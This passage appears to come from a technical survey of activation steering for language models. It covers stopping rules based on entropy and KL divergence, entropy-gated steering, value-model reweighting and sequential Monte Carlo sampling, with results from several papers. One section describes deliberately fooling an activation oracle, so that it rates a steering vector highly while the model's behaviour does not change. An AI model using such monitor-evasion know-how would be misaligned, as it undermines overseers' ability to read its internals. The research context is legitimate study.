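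*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the unsteered model to score the steered text. This catches text that the steered model is wrongly confident about, but it can miss loops, because any language model soon assigns high probability to further repetition. When one of the paper's three steering methods was used to steer toward honesty, the cross-entropy rose at high strengths. Answer length is another simple warning sign. When steering toward compassion, the same method lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above.

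Other searches check coherence or repetition directly:

- *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) looks for the strength that gives a chosen level of coherence. It starts with the range from 0 to 10, tests the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the text is more coherent than required or the lower half if it isn't. About ten tests narrow the range to less than 0.01. This assumes that coherence only falls as α rises.
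- *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at a strength of 15 and lowers it by 1 until the repetition disappears. It does this for each validation example and uses the average strength on the test set.

Both methods search for the strongest activation edit that keeps the text coherent, but neither stopping rule checks whether the edit has produced the intended behaviour.

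### Stopping on the target's probability

If the goal is a single token, the program can stop when that token's probability, which it has already computed for step 4, is high enough. The table shows the results of applying an entropy threshold of 0.8 bits, a target probability threshold of 0.5, and both together to the cases above and one new one.

| Result of the edit | Target | Entropy | Entropy test | Target test | Both |
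| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit A | 0.90 | 0.62 bits | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Edit B | 0.03 | 0.62 bits | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Rival rises too | 0.12 | 0.78 bits | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Target leads, 1,000 tokens share the rest | 0.60 | 4.96 bits | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| Eight wedding words | 0.125 each | 3.00 bits | Continue | Continue | Continue |

The two tests together are stricter than either one alone. If the entropy is at most 0.8 bits, the top token has a probability of at least 0.76, which leaves at most 0.24 for any other token. A target with a probability of at least 0.5 must then be the top token, so its probability is at least 0.76. For a single target token, though, the entropy test adds very little, because raising the target threshold to 0.76 would give the same assurance. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a target probability of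 0.97 or more also keeps the entropy below 0.8 bits, however the remaining probability is distributed.

For a concept, the probability has to come from somewhere other than one token of the steered model's output. A 2026 blog post, *Dreaming Vectors*, took it from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The author asked the oracle, for example, what group of animals the model was thinking about. Gradient descent then adjusted a random vector until the oracle gave the answer "Bird" a probability above 99%. The loss was

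L = max(0, −ln p − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

where p is the oracle's probability for the wanted answer. The first term becomes zero when p passes 99%, and the second keeps the vector's length near 1. The author then multiplied the vector by 300 and added it at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the model that the oracle was built to read.

When asked to name five animals, the steered model listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. The author roughly estimates that most of the concepts tried produced the intended effect about 40% of the time, even though the vectors had passed the 99% test. Steering toward owls had no effect. A vector meant to represent a male user also made the model answer in Dutch, because the loss did not penalize other effects.

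The author also tried to fool the oracle on purpose by penalising changes to the model's final-layer activations. This produced a second bird vector that the oracle rated above 99%, but with that vector the model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. Raising the multiplier to 1,000 made the text incoherent and still produced no birds. The pattern held in all three attempts, but the trick worked reliably only for birds. A search that avoids side effects can therefore find a vector that the oracle rates highly but that doesn't change the model's behaviour. The 40% estimate is better evidence of how often an ordinary search would fail, though the author never counted the failures exactly.

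The steered model's own probability would be a safer signal than the oracle's because it measures the output directly, but it would still cover only the next token.

### Adding a limit on side effects

A search can also limit how much an edit disturbs the output as a whole. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Stoehr and colleagues used to score faithfulness. With p for a token's steered probability and q for its original one, it is

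KL = Σ p log₂(p / q)

In the "roof" example, edit A has a KL divergence of 2.25 bits and edit B has 0.53 bits. Edit A is the useful one, and its divergence is higher because it has to move most of the probability to a token that had little. A search that selected only for low divergence would choose edit B.

The comparison should therefore be with the smallest divergence that the target's gain requires. Raising a token from probability q to p costs at least

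p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This minimum occurs when the other tokens keep the same proportions to one another. For raising the probability of "roof" from 0.125 to 0.90, the minimum is 2.250 bits, and edit A reaches 2.252. At least at this position, edit A changes the other tokens' probabilities hardly more than necessary.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) puts the gain and the cost into one objective:

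expected reward − λ × KL

Here λ controls the penalty for changing the model's output distribution. Suppose the reward is 1 for the target token and 0 for any other, and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. The optimal next-token distribution is then the original one with 1/λ added to the target's logit. With λ = 0.2, the logit increases by 5, which raises a target token's probability from 1% to 60%. An activation edit can only approximate this distribution. For a longer text, the expected per-token divergences add up, so an average of 0.1 bits per token comes to 20 bits over 200 tokens.

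Small pushes cause little KL divergence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions at a fixed KL budget and notes that the divergence grows with the square of the steering strength α. Halving a small α halves the gain in the target's logit but cuts the divergence to a quarter.

A very large divergence can rule out a candidate early. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures the divergence from the original probabilities to the steered ones at the first new token. At 12 or above (about 17 bits, if the paper uses natural logarithms), steering failed because the output was too disrupted to preserve any target. The program then tries one more strength, fits a straight line to estimate where the divergence would reach 12, and reruns the edit at 80% of that strength. If the line is above 12 at zero strength, the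 program abandons the edit. A low divergence doesn't show that an edit works, since an edit that does nothing has a divergence of zero.

### Predicting a judge's score from entropy and KL divergence

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tested whether signals like these predict successful steering. They steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters toward nine concepts, including London, weddings and anger. Each text began with "I think" and ran for 30 tokens. A judge rated each text for the concept and for coherence. The score, from 0 to 1, was the product of the two ratings.

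Jafari and colleagues use the branching factor as their entropy signal. It equals 2^H, with H in bits, and is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. The branching factor is 3.4 for the unedited "roof" example, 1.5 for each of edits A and B, and 8 for the eight wedding words. Jafari and colleagues compute it over only the most probable tokens and average it over the text.

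Their KL signal uses a different comparison from the one above. They multiply the steering vector itself by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens it favours, and then measure whether the edit moves the model's activations toward those tokens. With s for the probabilities that the steering vector produces alone, the signal is

KL(original ‖ s) − KL(steered ‖ s)

A positive value means the edit has brought the output closer to the vector's own tokens. Entropy does not indicate whether the output has moved toward or away from those tokens.

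Jafari and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the judge's score from α and summaries of the two signals. They used 70% of 1,152 steering conditions for training and the rest for testing.

| Judge | Variance explained (R²) | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.053 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.087 |

The signals are informative, but about half of the variation remains unexplained. Some of that is probably noise from the judges, who agreed well on the ranking of texts but not on the level of the scores (the averages were 0.22 and 0.40 in a check on 72 conditions). The two signals account for only part of the explained half, because α was also a predictor. The data cover only nine concepts, so it is unclear how well the forest would do on others.

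The examples in the paper count against stopping at low entropy. The branching factor rose with α in a fairly successful attempt to steer toward London, which scored 0.24, but showed no clear rise in an unsuccessful one, which scored 0.06. The better run rotated the activation toward the steering vector without changing the activation's length, while the other added the vector to the activation. Rotation did better in three of the four combinations of model and vector type, and the two methods were about equal in the fourth.

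Rising entropy isn't a reliable sign of success either. Two runs that steered toward Christianity had almost identical branching factors over the 30 tokens but scored 0.22 and 0.11. The KL signal distinguished them, since the output moved toward the vector's own tokens only in the better run. Jafari and colleagues picked these examples by hand to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often this happens.

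### Entropy over actions

Next-token entropy can also differ from the uncertainty that matters. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) studied Mixtral-8x7B as it repeatedly chose between two buttons with random rewards, writing a short thought before each choice. The model usually settled on one button after a few rounds, even when both had the same average reward.

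Rahn and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's choice between two buttons by sampling 25 responses to the same prompt and counting how many picked each button. If 20 pick the first button and 5 the second, the entropy is 0.72 bits, and the maximum is 1 bit. Raising the temperature varied the wording of the model's thoughts but had almost no effect on this entropy until the model stopped producing valid choices.

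Steering did change it. For each prompt, they recorded the activation z at the last token and the entropy h of the choice. The steering vector is

u = (1/Z) Σ h (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the average activation in that run of the game and Z is the sum of all the h values. Prompts that left the choice open count for more, so u points toward the activations typical of an undecided model. Adding it at layer 16 raised the entropy of the choice well beyond what temperature could achieve, and words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" became more common in the thoughts. A vector with the same entries in shuffled order had no effect. The vector also worked when the buttons became slot machines, and the method worked on a second model, DBRX.

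Both models are old, but the distinction still applies to the stopping rule. A search could measure the entropy of the outcome, such as whether a text is about weddings, instead of the entropy of the next token. The eight wedding words would then count as one outcome with an entropy of zero. Next-token entropy is attractive because it takes little compute, whereas outcome entropy requires many sampled texts per candidate and a judge to sort them. Low entropy still wouldn't show that the steering had worked, because a model that never writes about weddings also has an outcome entropy of zero.

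### When falling entropy tracks the right answer

Early stopping can work in reasoning tasks because low entropy often accompanies correct answers. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, asked when this link should hold. They estimated the entropy over final answers, given the reasoning so far, by sampling many completions of the same partial reasoning.

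This entropy can fall while the right answer becomes less likely. If a step of reasoning takes the right answer from 50% to 10% and the only wrong one from 50% to 90%, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47. The stepwise informativeness assumption rules this out on average. Let Δ be the change in the log probability of the right answer at one step. The assumption is that

E[Δ | entropy falls] > 0

so that, among the steps that lower the entropy, the right answer gains on average. Individual steps may still go wrong. The condition doesn't follow from training a model to predict text, because predictable reasoning need not be correct. Training on worked solutions with correct answers, or rewarding correct answers, should bring it closer.

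Testing the assumption at every step would have taken too much computation, so Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues measured the correlation between the entropy over answers and −log p of the right answer along each piece of reasoning. A positive value means the right answer tends to become more probable as the entropy falls, and a negative value means it tends to become less probable. The table shows the results for four of the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on algebra from the harder MATH set. "Tuned" models have had further training to follow instructions.

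| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Tuning improved the correlation in every row, but the base Qwen model's correlation was already strong, so the type of training isn't the whole explanation. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute the weak results on MATH to problems that are too hard for the model. That fits the smallest model in the table, but it fits less well for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had extra training for reasoning. Its correlation still fell from 0.80 on GSM8K to −0.77 on MATH, perhaps because its long solutions ran into the length limit.

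They also expect the link to fail on inputs unlike the training data and under adversarial conditions. A strong activation edit probably counts as an unfamiliar input, since it produces activations the model never had in training. A search that keeps drawing candidates until the entropy is low enough resembles an adversarial condition, because it selects for whatever lowers the entropy most easily, which may be extra confidence in a token the model already favoured.

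## Using entropy to choose which tokens to steer

A program can use output entropy to choose which tokens to steer, as well as when to stop a search. Most steering methods push at every token, although at most positions the model gives one token nearly all the probability. Adding 1 to a word's logit raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. A push strong enough to overturn a nearly certain token often harms the text, because usually only one continuation makes sense there. Where the model's output is uncertain, several continuations make sense, and the rest of the text may depend on which one the program draws.

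An entropy gate applies the push only at uncertain tokens:

m_t = 1 if H_t > τ, and m_t = 0 otherwise

Here H_t is the output entropy at token t and τ is the gate's threshold. An activation edit changes h_t to h_t + m_t αv, so it has no effect where m_t is 0. Raising τ reduces the share of tokens that the method steers.

High entropy means that several tokens are likely, but the choice may not matter, as between "however" and "but". The model may also give nearly all the probability to an unwanted token, such as the first word of a harmful answer. Entropy would then be low, and the gate would not steer there.

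### Reweighting the output at uncertain tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, use an entropy gate to make models more harmless, helpful and honest. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment, changes the output probabilities and leaves the activations alone. At each token, it works as follows:

1. The language model computes the next-token probabilities and their entropy.
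2. If the entropy is at or below the threshold, the program draws a token as usual.
3. If the entropy is above the threshold, a second network, the value model, reads the text with each of the ten most likely tokens appended. It estimates how good the finished answer will be in each case.
4. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(βV), where V is the estimate and β sets the strength. It rescales the results to sum to 1 and draws from them.

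Step 4 is the same as adding βV to each candidate's logit. With β = 1 and three candidates, it has the following effect.

| | A (V = 0) | B (V = 1) | C (V = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain token, before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Uncertain token, after | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Nearly certain token, before | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Nearly certain token, after | 90.7% | 2.5% | 6.8% |

At the nearly certain token, the program does the same amount of computation for much less effect. But if the value model gave C a score of 5 and the others 0, C would go from 1% to 60%, so a single bad estimate could put a nonsensical word into the text. The gate avoids both problems.

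The value model learns from about 117,000 answers, each with a score R from a reward model (a network trained to rate answers). Earlier methods trained the value model to predict R at every token, which led it to give almost the same value throughout an answer. Hu and colleagues require only the average over the answer's T tokens to match:

loss = ((1/T) Σ V_t − R)²

Individual tokens can then have different values. When the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through answers, the new value model for Qwen3-1.7B gave the inserted tokens values 4.8 standard deviations below the rest on one dataset, compared with 1.3 for the older kind of value model.

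To choose a gate, they compared high entropy with a sudden rise in entropy, position in the answer, a measure of how far back attention reaches, and random choice. They used two small models and 100 prompts from each of two datasets. High entropy gave the best scores for nearly every share of tokens steered. On harmful requests, steering the first tokens of the answer worked about as well when the share was small, probably because the uncertain tokens in those answers come early.

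In the main tests, scores usually peaked when the method steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more tokens didn't help or made the answers slightly worse. The best entropy threshold was around 1.0 for most models and tasks, which is 1.44 bits if the paper uses natural logarithms. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, out of 10, for 100 prompts of each kind. The last column shows the ratings for the developer's own version of the model, which had further training to follow instructions.

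| Model and prompts | No steering | Every token | Uncertain tokens | Developer's tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary requests | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary requests | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
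| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary requests | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

In five of the six rows, the gated and ungated versions score within 0.25 points of each other, so the gate's clearest benefit is speed. Steering every token takes about ten times the computation of ordinary generation, because the value model scores ten candidates for each token. Steering about 20% of tokens roughly matched the common method of generating eight answers and keeping the best, with about a quarter of the computation.

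Hu and colleagues also found that lower entropy after steering did not mean a better answer. As they raised β from 0.5 to 4, entropy kept falling, but scores often levelled off or dropped.

### Editing activations at uncertain tokens

An entropy gate is harder to combine with an activation edit because the edit happens in a middle layer, but the entropy is known only after the last layer. A program that waits for the entropy and then edits the next token's activation makes the edit one step too late.

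Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, measured how much this delay matters. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model work on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At tokens where the model's entropy exceeded 1.44 bits, the median entropy was 1.77 bits, and one token later it was 0.11 bits. Their method therefore discards the model's computation for the uncertain token and runs it again with the edit. Since few tokens are rerun, this increases the number of token runs by only 1 to 14%.

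The direction of the edit also comes from entropy. The model first solves 100 training problems, and the program records its activations and the entropy at each token. A small network, called a probe, then learns to map each activation h to a point z in a 128-dimensional ball with hyperbolic geometry. In this geometry, the amount of space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits branching structures such as the possible continuations of a solution. Training also finds a point ξ on the edge of the ball and arranges the activations so that low-entropy ones score lower on

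b(z) = ln(‖ξ − z‖² / (1 − ‖z‖²))

than high-entropy ones do. (This is the formula for a curvature of −1, while the method learns the curvature.) On new problems, the probe put 85 to 90% of pairs with clearly different entropies in the right order.

When the entropy exceeds the threshold, the program moves z a set distance along the shortest path toward ξ. It then looks for a change in h that would produce the new z, and reruns the token with that change. This pushes the activations toward those typical of a confident model. No step uses information about which answers are correct, so the method relies on confidence being correlated with correctness.

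Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on MATH-500 and on the 1,319 school-level test problems of GSM8K. Average accuracy over three probes rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.47 to 1.07 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.08 to 0.18 points on GSM8K. The GSM8K gains amount to one or two more correct answers. The method steered a median of 0.8 to 3.0% of the tokens in a solution.

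A test on all 5,000 MATH test problems, which include the 500, gives better evidence. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 75.82% to 76.78%. The edit corrected 134 wrong answers and made 86 right ones wrong, an imbalance unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0015). Accuracy rose by 0.52 percentage points on problems where the unsteered solution had at most ten uncertain tokens, and by about 2 points on the rest.

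The gate alone does not explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues applied other edits of about the same size through the same gate, with these average results over the six combinations:

| Edit at uncertain tokens | Change in accuracy | Problems fixed / broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toward ξ, hyperbolic probe | +0.64 points | 93 / 64 |
| Random direction (three tries) | −0.07 | 224 / 234 |
| Same kind of probe in ordinary flat space | −0.21 | 73 / 85 |
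| One fixed vector, low- minus high-entropy activations | −0.22 | 80 / 89 |
| Away from ξ | −0.53 | 69 / 91 |

The first row uses a single probe per combination, and the average over all three probes was +0.50. Pushing toward confidence with a fixed vector did not help, so the exact direction seems to matter a lot.

They also kept the hyperbolic probe and varied which tokens they edited. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model gained 1.8 points with edits at uncertain tokens, lost 0.2 with edits at every token, and lost 0.4 with edits at the start of each reasoning step. This supports the entropy gate, but the result comes from one run with one probe, and a gain of 1.8 points is nine problems.

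The edits changed the most likely token at only 3 to 11% of the steered positions. In one geometry problem, the first edit changed the course of the solution. The unsteered model took the wrong angle as the right angle and concluded that sin T = 1, while the steered model named the correct angle and reached √21/5. In most of the other problems that the method fixed, the first changed token was merely a choice of wording.

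The right threshold varies between models, so reusing one model's threshold on another can mean steering several times as many tokens as intended. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B had an average of 48 tokens per solution with entropy above 1.44 bits. Zhang and colleagues raised its threshold to 2.89 bits, which left about 8, similar to the number for the 1.5B model.

### Correcting the model's stored attention states

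Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, apply an entropy gate to the key-value cache. This is where a model stores what it has computed for each earlier token, so that attention can draw on it later. Their steering vector d is the average difference between the stored states for 20 prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and 20 that ask for a direct answer. They call the method entropy-gated density routing. After each new token, it changes the latest stored state in every layer by

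- +αd if the entropy is above 1.5 times a reference value,
- −0.3αd if the entropy is below 0.6 times the reference value,
- nothing otherwise.

The reference value is the average entropy in correct solutions. The method pushes the model toward step-by-step reasoning where it is uncertain and slightly away from it where it is confident. The program chooses the uncertain token before it applies the correction, so the correction can only influence later tokens.

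With the correction, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on 60 GSM8K problems rose from 51.7% (31 correct) to 61.7% (37 correct). This is weak evidence that the correction helps. If it fixed 12 problems and broke 6, for example, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper's p-value of 0.019 is for the difference in entropy between right and wrong answers, not the gain in accuracy.

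Kalhan and colleagues also set the entropy thresholds on the same 60 problems, and the 61.7% comes from the best of five values of α. All five beat the baseline, with 33 to 37 correct answers, which is mildly encouraging. However, they did not test the correction at every token or at random tokens, so the gain may come from the vector d rather than the gate.

### Steering random tokens

A method that keeps most of its effect while steering half the tokens may seem to have found the important half. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, show why this doesn't follow. They steer each token with probability p, regardless of the text:

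m_t ~ Bernoulli(p)

The steering vector is a sum of sparse autoencoder features that are more active in texts with the target behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxic language achieved by steering all of them. On Gemma 2 2B, steering fewer tokens also made the text more fluent, with lower perplexity and less repetition.

Random steering was less efficient for emotions. To get more than 75% of the full effect on fear and sadness, Eshraghi and colleagues had to steer up to 70% of the tokens, about what one would expect if every token contributed equally. The best steering strength also rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so comparisons at a single strength may understate how well sparse steering works.

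This paper did not test an entropy gate, but its results mean that a gate has to beat steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens, not just come close to steering every token. Hu and colleagues' entropy gate passed this test, and Kalhan and colleagues did not run it.

### Comparing gates at equal budgets

In a later paper, *Right Token, Right Time*, much the same team (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared gates directly. They gave each gate the same steering vector, layer, strength and budget (the share of tokens it may steer), so the gates differed only in which tokens they chose. They tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three goals for each model: less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. A classifier scored the texts.

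Two of the gates were new, and both measure how far the activation already points in the wanted direction. With u as the steering direction, scaled to length 1 and signed so that higher values are better, contrastive feature projection steers a token if

h_t · u ≤ τ

It spends the budget on tokens that express the target least. The other new gate, closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering, also takes recent tokens into account. It converts h_t · u to a standard score s_t and computes the shortfall from a goal s*, together with a running average of past shortfalls:

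e_t = s* − s_t

ē_t = 0.8 ē_{t−1} + 0.2 e_t

It then steers the token with probability

p_t = p₀ + e_t + 0.2 ē_t

cut off at 0 and 1, where p₀ sets the budget. The running average covers roughly the last five tokens. If the shortfall stays at a constant value e, it adds 1.2e to the probability. If it switches between e and −e from token to token, it adds only about 1.02e when the shortfall is positive. The gate therefore responds more to a text that has drifted off target than to a single off-target word.

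The two new gates changed behaviour the most in all six combinations of model and goal. At the smallest budgets, they changed it two to three times as much as the entropy gates or random steering did. The differences shrank as the budget grew, since all gates must then choose mostly the same tokens. With about half the tokens steered, the gate with memory reached 89 to 92% of the full effect on emotions.

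Most of the advantage over random selection came from measuring the current token. In a test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, choosing them at random reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Choosing them by the current token's shortfall alone reduced it by 0.21, and adding the running average increased the reduction to 0.24.

Eshraghi and colleagues also checked whether the steered models still answered ordinary requests well. The table shows results for Gemma with the toxicity vector and a budget of one half. The percentages show how often each judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

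| Tokens steered | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 23.0 |
| All | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Random half | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| Highest entropy | 54.0% | 54.0% | 28.1 |
| Least aligned with the target | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| Least aligned, with memory | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

The entropy gate did somewhat better than random steering here, which fits the idea that steering does less harm where the model is uncertain. At a budget of 20%, its answers won the most comparisons judged by GPT-5-mini (58.6%). But its effect on toxicity at small budgets was among the weakest, so it may have preserved quality partly by changing little.

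The comparison is slightly unfair to entropy gates because they acted one token late, using the entropy from the previous step. Any gate that runs the model only once per token must do this. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the uncertainty has usually passed by then, at least in mathematics. A fairer test would rerun the uncertain tokens, as Zhang and colleagues do. The entropy gates also used a fixed vector instead of Hu and colleagues' value model, which evaluates the candidates separately at each token.

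Even with better timing, entropy might be the wrong signal for steering toward an emotion such as fear. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, not whether the text already expresses fear. The alignment h_t · u measures that more directly, although it is only a proxy for what a reader would see in the text. In mathematics, no known direction represents "correct", so there is no equivalent alignment to measure and entropy is a more reasonable choice.

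### Trusting a guiding model only when it is certain

Some methods steer a large model with a small one that checks its tokens. For these methods, *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening when the small model's entropy is low. This only looks like the opposite of intervening when entropy is high, because the rule doesn't use the entropy of the model that writes the text.

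The guide has only 4 million parameters and decides whether to accept or reject each token that the large model proposes. With two options, its entropy can be at most 1 bit, and Zhu and colleagues found that it was often close to this maximum. Much of its advice was therefore little better than a coin toss. They measure its confidence by how far its entropy is below the maximum, which in bits is

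C = 1 − H_guide

The guide's confidence is 0.71 when it gives "reject" a probability of 0.95, but only 0.007 when that probability is 0.55. The method multiplies this confidence by a score for how rare the proposed word is, so that words such as "the" seldom trigger a check. If the product is high compared with its values for recent tokens, the guide may reject the word, and the large model's next most likely word replaces it. Otherwise, the method keeps the proposed word.

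This skipped about half of the guide's interventions. The paper reports a gain in "safety preference" of up to 15.6% over using the guide at every token, but that number combines helpfulness and harmlessness. In that comparison, on Mistral-7B-v0.1, helpfulness rose by 36.2 points and harmlessness fell by 5.5, where each score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Across five models and three safety datasets, the sparse version was more helpful in 14 of 15 comparisons and less harmless in 9. On the Mistral models in particular, skipping interventions seems to have traded some safety for helpfulness.

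The two rules are compatible because they use the entropy of different models. The large model's entropy indicates how easily a push could change the next word, and the guide's entropy indicates whether the guide has a clear preference about it. A program could require both conditions:

m_t = 1 if H_model > τ₁ and H_guide < τ₂

Hu and colleagues' method already does something similar. If the value model gives all ten candidates the same value, the factor e^(βV) cancels out when the program rescales the probabilities, so the value model has no effect. This doesn't protect against a value model that wrongly scores some candidates above others.

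Any rule that requires high entropy in the large model, including the combined rule, would still miss cases where the large model is nearly certain of a harmful word and the guide is nearly certain that the word should be rejected. Zhu and colleagues' rule can intervene in those cases. The guide's confidence may therefore be the more important condition for safety, if the guide is usually right when it is confident.

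## Keeping several partial texts and reweighting them

Steering can also mean selecting from the texts a model might write anyway. After a given prompt, some of those texts already contain the word "roof" or deal with weddings. The aim is to draw only from these, in the proportions in which the model itself would produce them. If p(x) is the model's probability of writing the whole text x, and φ(x) is a score for how well x meets the condition, the distribution to sample from is

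σ(x) = p(x) φ(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) φ(x) over all texts. In Bayesian terms, p is the prior, φ the likelihood and σ the posterior. If φ is 1 for texts that contain "roof" and 0 for all others, Z is the chance that the unsteered model writes "roof". The score can also be a classifier's probability, or e^(r/λ) for a reward r. In that case σ is the distribution that maximises expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the objective described earlier, now applied to whole texts.

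This definition gives some protection against texts that satisfy φ but are useless. A text that repeats "wedding" forty times would satisfy a φ based on word counts, but p gives it a tiny probability, so σ does too. The definition doesn't protect against mistakes in φ itself. If a classifier accepts fluent texts that aren't about weddings, σ includes them.

A program can sample from σ by generating whole texts and discarding the ones that fail, which takes 1/Z texts per success on average. This is impractical for rare targets. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, wanted stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and getting them this way could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

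### Why forcing the target gives the wrong texts

A much faster method blocks each token that would break the condition as it comes up. The output always meets the condition, but the texts appear in the wrong proportions. Suppose the first token is A or B, and the condition is that the second token is the target.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance that the target follows | Probability of both | Correct share of successes | Share if the target is forced |
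| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

When the model reaches the target unaided, 69% of the texts begin with B. Forcing the target at the second step cannot change the first token, so only 20% of the forced texts begin with B. In the other 80%, the target follows A, where it seldom fits.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a LLaMA model continuing "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. When forbidden tokens were blocked, the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. The filter allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, but then blocked the obvious ending of the word.

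Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, avoids some of these dead ends, but its goal is to find the single most probable text, which tends to be short. With a wide beam, the most probable continuation it found for "The Fed says" was "no". The model gives that complete answer a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but any particular long sentence is even less probable because the probability is divided among so many of them.

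### Extend, weight, resample

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N partial texts, called particles, and moves its effort toward the promising ones as they grow. Every particle starts empty with a weight of 1. The program then repeats these steps:

1. **Extend.** Draw one more token for each particle from a proposal distribution q.
2. **Weight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the factor given below.
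3. **Measure.** Compute the effective sample size, ESS = (Σw)² / Σw². It equals N if all the weights are equal and 1 if one particle has all the weight.
4. **Resample.** If the ESS is below a threshold, draw N particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Then make all the weights equal. Heavy particles tend to be copied and light ones to disappear.

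The factor in step 2 is

[p(x_t | x_<t) / q(x_t | x_<t)] × [ψ(x_≤t) / ψ(x_<t)]

Here x_t is the new token, x_<t the text before it and x_≤t the text including it. The first ratio corrects for the proposal q, so q can be the model itself, the model with a helpful extra prompt, or the model with an activation edit, without changing the target distribution. In the second ratio, ψ is the twist function, an estimate of how likely the partial text is to end in success. At the last token, the true score φ replaces ψ in the numerator. Finally, the program picks one of the finished texts with probability proportional to its weight.

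To see how this works in the example above, suppose we use four particles and draw each one's first token from the model itself. Suppose also that ψ is exactly right, with a value of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Since A has an 80% chance, a typical draw is three As and one B.

| Particles | First token | Weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies after resampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
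| 1, 2 and 3 | A | 0.1 each | 0.083 each | 0.33 each |
| 4 | B | 0.9 | 0.75 | 3 |

The effective sample size is 1.2² / 0.84, or about 1.7. This is below the threshold of 2, so the program resamples, which on average leaves one particle that starts with A and three that start with B. It can now force the target as the second token, so q is 1. The factor is 0.1/0.1 for the particle that starts with A and 0.9/0.9 for the others, so it is 1 for all four. All four texts contain the target, and three of them (75%) start with B, close to the correct 69%.

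That run was fairly lucky, because in 41% of runs none of the four particles starts with B, and resampling cannot bring B back. Averaged over all runs, the method returns a text with B 47% of the time with four particles and about 67% with 32. It only approaches the correct proportions as N grows.

A better proposal would help more than extra particles here. If q is proportional to p × ψ, the first step draws B with probability 0.69, the weights stay equal, and one particle is enough. But for real text, nobody knows the exact value of ψ.

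### Learning the twist function

The ideal twist is the expected final score given the text so far:

ψ*(x_≤t) = E[φ(x) | x_≤t]

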